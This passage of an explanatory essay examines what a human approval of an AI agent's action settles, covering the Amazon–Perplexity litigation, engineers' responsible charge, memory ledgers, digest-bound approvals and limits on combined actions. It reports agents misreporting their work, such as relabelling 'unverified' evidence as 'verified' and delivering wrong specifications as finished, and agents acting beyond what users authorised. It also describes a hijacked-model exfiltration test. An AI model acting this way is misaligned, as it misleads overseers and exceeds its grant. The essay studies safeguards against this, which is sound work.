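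Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit held that a company with its users' permission to enter their Facebook accounts broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared this to a man who borrows a friend's key to a bank deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw him out, and the friend's permission does not let him back in. In March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to FindLaw's summary, the court reasoned that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's authorization.

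The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on August 4, 2026. Its decision depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches pages from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The digital-rights group EFF had stressed this point in a brief supporting Perplexity, and the court found EFF's description the clearest.

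Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity had described the Assistant as acting like an efficient human shopper, and that servers that direct purchases are not passive. The judges held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), without choosing between the two comparisons. They were also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose shoppers to prosecution for using an agent, because the same law carries criminal penalties.

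The ruling doesn't establish that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. If the user was the only one who accessed Amazon's computers, the court didn't have to examine whether anyone else had permission. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns AI companies not to read the decision as protection from contract, tort or intellectual property claims, and advises them to avoid direct connections between their own servers and other companies' sites. An agent that works through a remote browser, as ChatGPT's agent mode does, may therefore be in a weaker legal position than Comet.

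Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban. This left the August ruling in place.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of giving the appeals court an account that was inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers did more than the judges believed, the factual basis of the August ruling would be in doubt. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. In its notice to shoppers,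 Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon argues that shopping agents, like food delivery apps, should respect a business's decision not to take part.

This approach shifts attention to the person who approved. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, and whether Amazon could bring claims against them. The analyst could face a similar problem if the AI agent uploads the renewal to the customer's purchasing portal and the portal's terms forbid automated access. The analyst can let the agent use their login, but that doesn't waive those terms.

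### Sealing plans drawn by someone else

Licensed engineers have an unusually formal power to approve plans. Many construction drawings need an engineer's seal before a building authority will accept them, and the seal shows that a qualified person takes responsibility for the design. However, under the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the main American association for licensed engineers, even a licensed member may not sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans that were not prepared under their direction and control.

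Engineers call the required involvement *responsible charge*. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets it as active engagement from conception to completion, and does not count a review of finished drawings by an engineer who took no part in the design. Some state laws, however, let an engineer adopt another's work after checking it thoroughly.

The NSPE's view is stricter than the rule for ratification. A sales director can learn the facts of an unauthorised deal afterwards and adopt it, but the NSPE holds that an engineer can't make up for missing supervision by reading the finished plans, however carefully.

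The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied these duties to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer used AI-assisted drafting software to design changes to groundwater infrastructure and gave the output only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI itself. It took a more favourable view of a report that the same engineer had drafted with AI and checked thoroughly, but criticised the engineer for putting the client's confidential information into a public AI tool.

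The opinion is guidance on one set of facts, and state licensing boards handle enforcement. It also leaves unclear what an engineer must do to have directed the work when an AI agent generates a complete design from a short request. Setting the design criteria, choosing between options and checking the calculations at each stage would be more convincing evidence of direction than one approval at the end.

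### Giving an approval a defined legal effect

Blycha and colleagues want to settle what an approval means before anyone acts on it. They start with Slack, a workplace chat program where a team member can now approve an AI agent's request for extra permissions. They consider this kind of approval adequate for a low-risk act inside one organisation. In a high-risk deal between companies, it leaves three legal questions to be resolved later: whether the approver had authority, whether the act binds the principal and whether the other side may rely on it.

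Their proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would put these answers into a *smart legal instrument*, a legal document paired with code that software can apply. Before an AI agent acts, a checking program compares the proposed act with the instrument and can allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named person. If that person approves, the system carries out exactly the act described in the request. The other company's system can verify the approval independently.

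In the renewal, as in Blackburn and colleagues' design, only the director's approval would count for a 20% offer. The customer's software could confirm that approval before the customer accepted. The customer could rely on it because both companies had signed a contract agreeing to accept the system's decisions.

Most approvals would happen in advance, when the responsible person agrees the clauses. Blycha and colleagues compare this to an investor setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares, where we fairly attribute the resulting trades to the investor. They acknowledge that clauses can omit things, so an agent could respect a spending ceiling and a list of approved customers while misleading those customers about prices. They propose adding a second check against a standard written in ordinary language, and escalating anything that satisfies the code but seems to breach the standard.

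The researchers Nicholas Jennings, Michael Wooldridge and Gopal Ramchurn have made a more modest request. In an open letter of October 2026, cited by Blycha and colleagues, they urged the UK's AI minister to support common standards that would let an agent "prove whom it acts for and show the limits of its authority". Such standards would help a customer notice when an agent lacks authority, but would not by themselves determine whether a contract exists.

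The full architecture is untested, though simulations to measure how well it works are planned. Much of its legal force would come from ordinary contract law. The software company could get part of the benefit now by writing into its customer contracts that discounts above 10% are valid only with the director's signature, which would make it hard for a customer to claim that it reasonably believed otherwise. The architecture would add an automatic check that the signature exists. It would do less for dealings with companies that have not joined, where a customer that accepted a 20% offer by email could still argue apparent authority.

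## What a person settles by confirming an AI's assumption

Suppose the sales director, rather than the analyst, had approved the three-year renewal. That would settle the discount, because the discount is the director's decision. But the plan also assumes that the contact on file is current, and if that person left the customer in March, the director's approval doesn't change that. In confirming this assumption, the director is at best recalling where the contact works.

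### What could settle each assumption

What an approver's yes is worth depends on what the assumption is about:

| What the assumption concerns | What could settle it | What the approver's yes contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The approver's own preference | The approver's answer | The decision itself |
| A fact about the world | A check of records or events | Evidence, as good as the approver's knowledge |
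| Another person's wish | That person's answer | A second-hand report |
| An organisation's rule | The rule, or someone who may grant an exception | Nothing, unless the approver may grant exceptions |
| A technical judgement | An expert's check of the method and data | Little, unless the approver is such an expert |

In the renewal example, the analyst's confirmation settles only when the offer goes out. The analyst runs the account and no rule sets a date, so the offer should go out this week if the analyst wants it to.

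Whether the contact is current is a question of fact, which the agent could check by looking for a recent reply from that address or a bounced message. The analyst's confirmation is good evidence if they spoke to the contact yesterday, but weak evidence if they last dealt with the customer a year ago.

Only the customer can settle whether it wants a three-year term. The analyst has the right to offer one, but agreeing with the plan's assumption that the customer wants one doesn't make it true. The easiest solution is to quote both one-year and three-year prices and let the customer choose.

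The discount and the usage records both depend on rules, so the question about the discount goes to the director and the one about the records to whoever is responsible for customer data.

None of the five is a technical judgement, but the agent may have based the 20% on one. For example, its analysis of past deals may have suggested that customers who get 20% off renew more often.

### How a guess becomes a premise

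The analyst's click can cause trouble long after the renewal. Four steps are enough to turn the agent's guess about the discount into something that looks like company policy:

1. The request doesn't mention a discount, so the agent writes "20% discount" into the plan.
2. The analyst approves the plan.
3. The agent's memory stores "20% discount confirmed for this customer".
4. Six months later the customer wants extra licences, and the agent reads the note and applies 20% again without asking.

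At step 2, an analyst with a 10% limit agreed to only one offer. The stored note leaves out the analyst, the limit and the fact that the agent came up with the figure. Neither the agent that drafts the later order nor a new analyst who sees "confirmed" on the screen has a reason to check the note.

Memory systems can lose this history even when the user never agreed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 160 scenarios for *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version the user agrees, and in another the user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. When a colleague's invitation arrives months later, the assistant should accept it directly if the user agreed to the arrangement. If the user ignored the proposal, the assistant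 should ask first.

An agent got credit for a pair only if it handled both versions correctly. Four models were each tested with no history, with the full transcript, and with each of four memory systems, and the best score was 23%. With the full transcript, scores ranged from 3% to 14%, so the agents often had the evidence but failed to use it.

Chen and colleagues also inspected what two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored. Of the ignored proposals that stayed in memory, between 86% and 100% were stored as confirmed information or facts about the user. LangMem, a separate memory system, made the same mistake. When an assistant suggested choosing author-narrated audiobooks, the user replied by asking when their passport expired. LangMem recorded the suggestion as the user's preference, and all four models later followed it when buying a book. A confirmation from someone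 without the authority to give it is probably harder to catch than these invented ones, because anyone who checks the transcript will find a real confirmation.

Giving an assistant more memory can make it more likely to act on proposals the user ignored. Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals to one memory system without noting whether the user had accepted them. The share of ignored proposals that the model Qwen3.8-Flash acted on rose from 26% to 53%.

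Agents also build on unsupported assumptions outside tests designed to make them do so. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, had annotators read 360 logs of agents at work and found that in 43 of them an agent broke a duty the task imposed. Agents made unsupported assumptions in 29 of the 43, and in eight an agent upgraded the status of evidence, for instance from "unverified" to "verified". One of the three log collections contained only failed tasks, so the proportions may not hold for agents in general.

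### Asking the user or checking the world

It is easiest to keep a guess from becoming a premise before the agent asks for approval, by sending the question to a source that can answer it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, classified 19,022 decision steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Only 10.9% of the steps depended on something the user had to supply, such as a preference. In the other 89.1%, the agent could find the answer through records, calculations, earlier messages or the company's rules. Identifying the right customer or booking accounted for about a third of all steps. In 645 steps, the agent asked the user for something it could have looked up.

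Li and colleagues built a system called PROUR that chooses at each step between acting, asking the user and checking. It has a model propose five interpretations of what the user wants and estimate, for each interpretation *k*, a probability distribution *pₖ* over possible next actions. It then computes two scores from the entropy *H*, which is zero when the model is sure of one action and grows as the probability spreads out:

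*uncertainty about the goal* = *H*(average of the *pₖ*) − average of the *H*(*pₖ*)

*uncertainty about the world* = average of the *H*(*pₖ*)

Suppose the model considers two interpretations of the renewal request. If it would certainly draft a one-year offer under one and a three-year offer under the other, each distribution has zero entropy, but their average is an even split with an entropy of about 0.69. All the uncertainty is about the goal, so the agent should ask the user. If the model instead gives the same two contacts equal probability under both interpretations, the entropy is still about 0.69, but all the uncertainty is about the world, so the agent should check the records. PROUR asks when the goal score exceeds 0.25, otherwise checks when the world score exceeds 0.20, and otherwise acts. It considers the goal first because what the agent needs to look up may depend on what the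 user wants.

With the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent, PROUR raised average success across the two kinds of task from 17.4% to 28.2% and cut the number of steps from 28.9 to 21.3. The best earlier method, which only asks users, reached 23.6%. A version of PROUR that could only ask reached about 25%, and one that could only check reached about 23%. Checking alone worked well on the airline tasks but did slightly worse than the unaided agent on the shop tasks. With a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised success from 37.1% to 48.2%.

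PROUR has only two sources to consult, and the renewal needs more. If the agent is unsure whether to offer one year or three, PROUR would have it ask the analyst, although it is the customer who knows the answer. Li and colleagues also count company rules as facts about the world. The agent can therefore look up the 10% limit, but it would need the director to grant an exception, and PROUR gives it no way to ask.

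### When the request takes something for granted

Sometimes the user's own instruction contains the unproven assumption. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that only one reservation fits. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose that an agent may act on such an instruction only if every claim behind it meets at least one of three conditions:

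- **Settled:** what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
- **Resolved:** the agent raised the claim as an open question, and the user decided it or explicitly authorized the action as it stands.
- **Disclosed:** the agent told the user about the claim while the action could still be undone.

They tested 36 older models on 16 requests of this type, each calling for an irreversible action. When only one record matched, the models acted in 80% of runs. When two matched and the search listed both, they acted in 20%. When the search showed one record but gave the total as two, they acted in 54%. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, looked up the second record and never acted.

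When the search returned one record and gave no hint of another, even the newest models acted in at least 93% of runs. Better reasoning couldn't have helped if the results contained no sign of a second record. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read looks the same whether one record matches or two, then until it asks, it will act equally often in both cases.

A false assurance from the user made models less likely to act in one kind of task and more likely in another. In the first, the user said that a record, such as a folder, was empty when its item count showed otherwise. Among 27 models that reliably acted when the claim was true, wrongful action fell from 67% to 28% when the user stated it, apparently because the models could compare the claim with the record. In the second, users said that only one reservation matched when the search counted two, and 18 models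 acted in 78% of runs, up from 65% without the assurance. The analyst's "yes, 20% is fine" could similarly make an agent less likely to look up the limit.

Asking a user to confirm an assumption doesn't help if the answer can't show whether the assumption is right. In a retail test, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned that customer first, 13 older models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The two newest models tested changed an account 14 times after questioning whether it was the right one. Ten of those changes followed an answer that could not distinguish the two customers, and none followed an answer that could. Requiring a matching street address in the search eliminated wrong-account changes, provided the user knew the address and gave it truthfully. The models then completed 66.5% of tasks,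 compared with 66.0% when there was only one such customer.

The standard itself has a similar gap. If the agent asks "Is a 20% discount allowed?" and the analyst says yes, the claim counts as resolved and the agent may act. Accepting the user's answer works for Sophia Silva, who can say which of her own bookings to cancel. For a company's plans, the standard must also require that the person who answers can settle that particular claim.

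### A ledger of what the user has agreed to

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy for lost history, a ledger that sits alongside the agent's ordinary memory. After each session, a model reads the new dialogue and updates the entries. Each entry records the arrangement, who proposed it, its limits, any earlier version, the supporting dialogue and one of five statuses:

| Status | What happened | What the check does before an action |
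|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The user accepted the arrangement | Allows actions that match it |
| Scoped | The user accepted it within limits | Allows actions only inside the limits |
| Pending | The assistant proposed it and the user has not accepted | Requires confirmation |
| Revised | The user replaced it | Follows the new version |
| Rejected | The user refused it | Requires confirmation |

The check runs before any action with outside effects. The agent's own model finds the relevant ledger entry and judges whether the action fits it, and fixed rules then allow or block the action. If the action passes, a second check retrieves six related exchanges from the original conversation, in case the ledger missed a proposal or a change of mind. If the first check fails to run, the action goes ahead, which is a risky default for payments or data transfers.

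Chen and colleagues tested the ledger with two models, giving each either the full transcript or one of four memory systems. In all ten combinations, the agents handled more pairs correctly with the ledger, with the share rising from 6–21% to 36–56%. Unauthorised actions fell from 22–57% of the relevant cases to 8–13%. Some of the gain comes from the checks alone. With one memory system, DeepSeek-Flash handled 27% of pairs correctly using the same checks without a ledger, and 44% with the ledger. Qwen3.8-Flash rose only from 36% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

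Real users also rarely accept proposals as clearly as the users in these scenarios. Of 395 assistant proposals in real chatbot conversations, users explicitly accepted only 7%. For 41%, they carried on with the proposed activity without saying yes. They may have agreed to it just this once, or not noticed a lasting arrangement.

The ledger has a field for who proposed an arrangement but none for who confirmed it, and it does not record whether that person was entitled to confirm it. This omission is reasonable for a personal assistant, since people mostly decide how to handle their own invitations. In the renewal, however, the entry would list the agent as proposer, a 20% discount as the content, "confirmed" as the status and the analyst's click as the evidence. Every field would be accurate, and the check would let the offer through whether or not the analyst was entitled to approve the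 discount.

A company could add to the entry the confirmer's name and the source of their right to decide, and keep the entry pending until someone with that right confirms it. Another agent's approval should not be enough because, as Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding*, an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility to someone. Dykstra also recommends tracking assumptions so that the system can invalidate them later. The contact's details would need this tracking even if they were correct at the time.

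An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that reviewers often need evidence of authorization to judge whether a run met its duty. They took 81 pairs of runs, each with one run that met its duty and one that broke it, and removed the evidence of whether the person or agent that acted had been authorized. In 68 pairs the two records became identical, so no reviewer could have told which run was compliant. Restoring the evidence made 65 of those 68 pairs distinguishable again.

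### Assumptions that agents label but don't ask about

A ledger or a better choice of source doesn't help if the agent doesn't disclose an assumption. *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) studied this in engineering design. Its agent reads a written brief for a part, such as a bracket, and turns it into an exact specification of loads, supports and material. Software then works out the stiffest shape. Of the 50 briefs in the study, 40 were complete, seven lacked a fact that would change the design, and three described impossible problems that the agent should refuse.

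When the agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and couldn't ask questions, it handled 44 of the 50 briefs correctly and delivered wrong specifications as finished for the other six. All six passed every automatic check, because those checks mostly test whether the software can solve the problem and can't show whether it is the problem the engineer set. One error produced a part with effectively no material to carry the intended load. When the agent could ask questions, it got all 50 right. A script that had the reference solution answered those questions, so results with real engineers would probably be worse.

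Yang and Wang then had the agent label the source of every value and let it ask only about values it had labelled as assumed. It handled 47 briefs correctly. In each of the three failures, it had labelled the faulty item as assumed but had not asked about it. The agent asked questions about only five briefs, although 24 of the 47 specifications it delivered contained at least one item labelled as assumed, not counting material properties, which it often looked up and still labelled that way. Claude Opus 5.5 made three errors under the same rules, two of them on items it had labelled as assumed and not asked about.

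Showing the labels to the approver would help only a little. In a version where the agent labelled its values but couldn't ask, the labels marked all eight wrong specifications, but they also marked 25 of the 39 correct ones, so most specifications marked "assumed" were correct.

Agents could ask more questions instead of making assumptions, but that burdens the people who answer. In the same study, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 59 questions when it could ask freely, and 45 of them were about complete briefs. Yang and Wang did not check whether each of the 45 was needless, but the model got only one more complete brief right than the version that had to guess. The other 14 questions were about incomplete briefs and accompanied five corrections. Claude Opus 5.5 asked only seven questions and got 46 briefs right. Two of its four errors were mistakes with units, which a question about a missing fact would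 not have prevented.

This is a good reason not to ask about everything, but the renewal would need only three questions inside the company: one for the analyst about timing, one for the director, and one for whoever is responsible for customer data. Yang and Wang suggest requiring agents to resolve every assumption that would change the design before they release it. They have not tested this, and they warn that a blanket rule could just add friction.

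### When the approver cannot judge the answer

When an agent raises a technical judgement with someone who has the authority to decide it, the question can remain unsettled because that person may lack the competence to judge it. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, examines statistical methods for estimating cause and effect. AI can now run these methods from a one-line request, but whether the result means anything depends on assumptions that a reader can't check from the output.

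In one of Ashton's examples, analysts at a health plan ask an AI whether a care programme saved money by comparing the change in costs among members in the programme with the change among members outside it. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups' costs would have moved in parallel without the programme. The comparison group comes from a different insurance product with different rules for processing claims, and the data cover only two periods before the programme began, too few to test the assumption. The AI still reports a statistically significant saving with a narrow margin of error.

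In another example, an AI finds that a reading programme raised test scores in 30 school districts, but the state had changed tests that year. In a third, a pay audit after a merger finds no disparity because it matches employees by job title, even though a "Senior Analyst" at one firm did the work of a "Manager" at the other.

A school board that receives such a report may have full authority to continue the reading programme, but it could not learn from the report that the test had changed. Asking the AI whether the data suit the method is a poor substitute for an expert check, because models' answers tend to match what users seem to want to hear. These examples are composites, so they illustrate how an approver can go wrong but not how often it happens.

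Ashton proposes an "Analysis Contract" under which analysts, before claiming to have found a cause, must establish that the method suits the data, audit the data, and state in advance what result would count against the claim. This moves the technical judgement to people who can make it, before the report reaches the board.

The same problem would arise in the renewal if the agent justified the 20% discount with its analysis of past deals. Salespeople may have given the largest discounts to customers who were going to renew anyway, in which case the analysis is weak evidence of what a discount achieves. The director can still approve the discount, and the approval is valid as a decision about price, but it doesn't confirm the analysis. The company should therefore record the approval and the analysis separately, and leave the analysis pending until someone who understands the deal data has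 checked it.

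## Which actions an approval covers, and for how long

Suppose the sales director, who has the right to approve a 20% discount on the three-year renewal, does so on Monday by clicking a button labelled "approve". Clicking the button doesn't specify whether the approval covers only the draft on the director's screen or also a corrected draft on Thursday, an offer to someone else at the customer, or the same discount on extra licences next year.

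### Nine limits on an approval

The scope of an approval has at least nine dimensions, and a company can limit each one separately:

| Dimension | What it limits | In the director's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The operation the agent may perform | Send an offer, but not sign a contract |
| Target | The person, record or system affected | The contact on file at this customer |
| Amount | The money or quantity involved | $480,000 over three years |
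| Data | The information the agent may use or pass on | The offer, but not the usage records |
| Purpose | The task the action serves | This renewal |
| Agent | Which agent may act | The one that drafted the offer |
| Plan version | The draft the approval refers to | The second draft |
| Period | When the approval starts and ends | Until 6 p.m. on Friday |
| Number of uses | How often the agent may rely on it | Once |

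If the approval leaves one of these open, the agent has to fill it with an assumption.

Software can easily check amounts and dates by comparing them with a numerical limit, but limits on how data is used are harder to check. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which proposes shared safety limits for groups of agents, gives the example of a contact's phone number that ends up in calendar notes. The agent may well have permission to write calendar notes, but not to include the phone number.

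Purpose is probably the hardest limit to set on an approval. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), the person who starts a task declares which resources and types of action it needs, and software refuses anything else. The software can't distinguish between actions that the declaration describes in the same way. In tests with deliberately harmful actions, 18 got through, and 14 of those were the same type of action as one the task required, such as creating a calendar event.

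A limit can also get lost between the approval and the action. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, but then gives the agent a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks that permission properly and has no way of knowing about Alice. Zhou and Zhang's condition for avoiding this is that

*effects the controls allow* ⊆ *effects the approval allows*

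The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. Sending the summary to Bob would break the condition even though the agent's permission is genuine. In *SUDP* (2026), a protocol for agents that need passwords or other secrets, the user signs a grant for one specific operation instead of giving the agent general permission. A separate custodian holds the secret, checks the grant and carries out the operation.

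### Plans, steps and standing rules

People can approve a single step, a whole plan or a standing rule, and each of these leaves different things undecided:

| What the person approves | What it settles | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| A step, such as one email | The exact action, if the prompt shows all of it | Whether later steps are acceptable, and what the steps add up to |
| A plan | The aim and the main steps | The content of steps the agent has not prepared yet, and what happens if the plan changes |
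| A standing rule, such as "always allow emails to this customer" | That one kind of action needs no more prompts | The content, timing and number of all future actions of that kind |

When the analyst approved the renewal plan, the last step may have read only "send the offer". Nobody can approve the wording of an email before it is written, so a plan approval works best with a second approval after the email is drafted and before it is sent.

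Standing rules set the fewest limits on what is approved. Wang and colleagues mention the session-wide permissions in GitHub's Copilot CLI and the "always allow" option in Claude Code, which replace many decisions with one made in advance. Session-wide permissions expire when the session ends, but a stored rule with no end date lasts until someone remembers to remove it.

*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on programming with agents, says that an approval should cover one exact effect and never a goal. That seems right for sending an offer but too strict for letting an agent start work, since most useful tasks begin with little more than a goal.

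### Tying an approval to one exact action

The lecture and Blackburn and colleagues describe much the same procedure for making an approval exact. It has five steps:

1. **Fix the proposal.** Software writes the action in a standard form, with set field names and set formats for numbers and dates. Otherwise "$480,000" and "480000.00 USD" would look like different proposals.
2. **Compute a digest.** A hash function turns the standard form into a short string of characters. Changing even one digit of the price produces a completely different string.
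3. **Show the approver the same content.** The approval applies to that digest, so the screen has to show the fields from which the software computed it.
4. **Recheck before acting.** The software computes the digest again from the action it is about to take and compares the two.
5. **Use the approval once.** The software marks the approval as spent, so that nobody can present it a second time.

For the renewal, the digest could be

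*digest* = *Hash*(action | recipient | offer file | total | purpose | plan version | expiry | nonce)

where the nonce is a random number that makes each approval unique. The offer may go out only if

*may send* = (*digests match*) ∧ (*not expired*) ∧ (*not used*) ∧ (*preconditions still hold*)

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose that at 10:00 the director approves the offer, which is addressed to the customer's purchasing manager. At 10:05 a colleague updates the customer's file because the purchasing manager has left and the finance manager has taken over. At 10:10 the agent is ready to send the offer.

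If the agent has replaced the recipient with the new contact, the digests differ and the software blocks the email. But if the offer is exactly as the director approved it, the digests match even though a relevant fact has changed. The software must also check the precondition that the recipient is still the contact on file, or the offer will go to someone who no longer works there.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) offers an alternative to comparing digests. Its system stores the complete proposed call while the approver decides, lets the agent do other work, and then resumes exactly the stored call. This keeps the details from changing, but on its own it would send the offer to the purchasing manager. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also ties the approval to the current state of the task's data. In its example, someone approves an invoice payment and the company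 then blocks the supplier. The approval no longer counts, even though the payment request is unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues' system also marks the approval as used before the action starts, so if the program crashes halfway, the agent has to ask again. An extra prompt is less trouble than sending two offers or paying an invoice twice.

If the recipient changes, the whole offer goes back to the director, even though the analyst was entitled to choose the contact. The company could have the director approve the price and term and the analyst approve the recipient and date, with the software requiring both approvals. A new contact would then void only the analyst's approval. Blackburn and colleagues instead have every approver approve the same digest, which causes more repeat prompts but means that nobody approves one part without seeing the rest of the deal.

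None of this establishes that the director may grant 20%, which takes a separate check of the approver's own authority.

### When an approved action does more than the approval

A digest covers what the agent requests, but the result can include more. In another version of Zhang and colleagues' invoice example, the agent changes the invoice's status to "paid", as approved. The database automatically adds an unapproved notification and reports success.

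Their system, EffectMatch, has the approving party specify the permitted changes in advance. Call these *A*. It then runs the command without making it final, records the actual changes *E*, and compares the two:

- If *E* = *A*, the changes become final.
- If *E* ≠ *A*, the system undoes them all.
- If the system can't establish that it has seen every change, it does not treat the action as a success.

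The agent may not write *A* or report *E* itself, since it would then be marking its own work.

On 12 business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct run through and caught the error in all 39 combinations of task and fault, each tried three times. On 206 public tasks, it let every correct run through and stopped every incorrect change tested. The researchers introduced the faults themselves, and the method depends on someone having listed the ways a tool can change things. It also suits databases better than email, because nobody can undo a sent offer. With email, the system can only stop later steps from building on the mistake.

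### Limits that several actions share

Suppose the company also caps the discounts the analyst may give this customer at $60,000 a year in total. Two agents work for the analyst, one on a renewal and one on an order for extra licences, and each prepares a $40,000 discount. Both agents use the quoting tool at the same moment to check whether their discount fits under the cap. The tool finds no earlier discounts and reports that each one fits. Both offers go out, for a total of $80,000.

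Each check was correct when the tool made it. The mistake was to count a discount only after the offer had gone out. The usual remedy is to reserve the amount first, and to allow an action only if

*used* + *reserved* + *requested* ≤ *limit*

For the first agent, 0 + 0 + 40,000 is within the limit, so the tool reserves $40,000. For the second, 0 + 40,000 + 40,000 is $20,000 over the limit, so the tool refuses the offer or refers it to the director. The tool has to check and reserve in one indivisible step, because otherwise both agents could pass the check before either reservation exists. Blackburn and colleagues' system makes the reservation before it issues the single-use credential that permits a payment.

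If the customer declines the offer, the tool releases the $40,000. If the connection fails and nobody can tell whether the offer went out, Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and treating the amount as possibly spent until the service confirms what happened. This may delay a legitimate discount, but releasing the amount sooner would risk going over the limit.

Retries make this worse. In ordinary software, a repeated request carries the same identifier as the original, so the receiving service can detect the duplicate and ignore it. An agent that gets no answer may instead reword the request, split it in two or switch to another tool, and the service then treats the retry as a new request. The reservation still helps because, with the first $40,000 on hold, a second attempt at $40,000 would exceed the limit unless the system recognised it as the same offer.

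### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Some combinations of actions are forbidden even though each action is allowed on its own and no total is involved. For example, the agent may read the customer's usage records, and it may email outside companies, but if it does both, the customer's data can end up at the pricing service.

Muruaga's system keeps a history of the types of action taken in a session and a list of pairs that must not occur together. If the agent has done one half of a pair, the system refuses the other half. Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can then produce a forbidden result, under these conditions:

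- Every forbidden result requires some pair of action types, and the list contains at least one such pair for each result.
- The system checks actions one at a time.
- The list does not change during the session.

The proof is that the agent would need both actions of a listed pair to reach the forbidden result. When it requested the second, the first would already be in the history, so the system would refuse the request.

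The first condition matters most. In one benchmark, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when a single pair was missing. The lists are fairly short, with three to nine pairs for each area of work that Muruaga tested.

In a tougher test, Muruaga assumed that an attacker had taken over the model and inserted a harmful action into each run. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the system, depending on the area, and in none with it.

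The renewal shows why such lists are hard to write. The agent has to read the customer's file and then email the customer, who is outside the company. A ban on reading confidential files and emailing outsiders in the same session would block the offer. Muruaga lets the declared purpose permit a pair of actions in advance, but if "email an outsider" is a single type of action, that exception would also cover emails to the pricing service. The company would need separate types for emailing the customer and emailing anyone else.

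This also prevents some useful work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved every one that had no other problem. Approvals recovered a bit over a third of the loss. Real approvers would presumably take longer and sometimes refuse.

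### Approving exploration first

An agent often has to explore before it can say what it needs. Zhou and Zhang suggest *staged authorization*, in which the user first approves limited exploration. The agent then uses what it learns to look for a plan within its existing grant, and requests any expansion of that grant separately.

In their notation, *G* is the set of permissions the agent already has, and *A*(*π*) is the set that a plan *π* requires. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent looks for one where

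*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

If the agent can complete the task with the permissions it already has, it can go ahead without asking for more. Otherwise, it can ask for specific extra permissions, propose a more modest result, or ask the user what matters most.

For the renewal, the first approval could let the agent read the current contract, the price list and the discount rules, but not send anything. The agent could then draft an offer with a 10% discount, but would have to ask separately to offer 20% or to read the usage records. Unlike the approval of a finished plan, this first approval comes before the agent does its reading.

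Approval in stages adds prompts, so Zhou and Zhang also want agents to reuse approvals where they can. One approval could reasonably cover several calls that carry out a single decision. To send the offer, for example, the agent might create a document, attach it to a message and send the message. The approval is still used only once if the three calls produce the one effect the director approved.

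Reusing an approval seems safe if the facts behind it are still true and the new call serves the same decision, stays within every limit in the approval, and comes before it expires. A reminder on Wednesday with the same offer attached might qualify if the director had approved "this offer and one reminder". A 20% discount on next year's licences would need its own approval, because it is a new decision about price.

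A time limit on each approval is a crude but useful safeguard, since no system can recheck every fact that mattered to the approver. The UT Austin lecture uses 15 minutes in its example, which would suit an email that is ready to send. An offer that the director approves on Monday for release on Thursday needs a longer limit and a more thorough recheck.

### How payment law links approval to amount and payee

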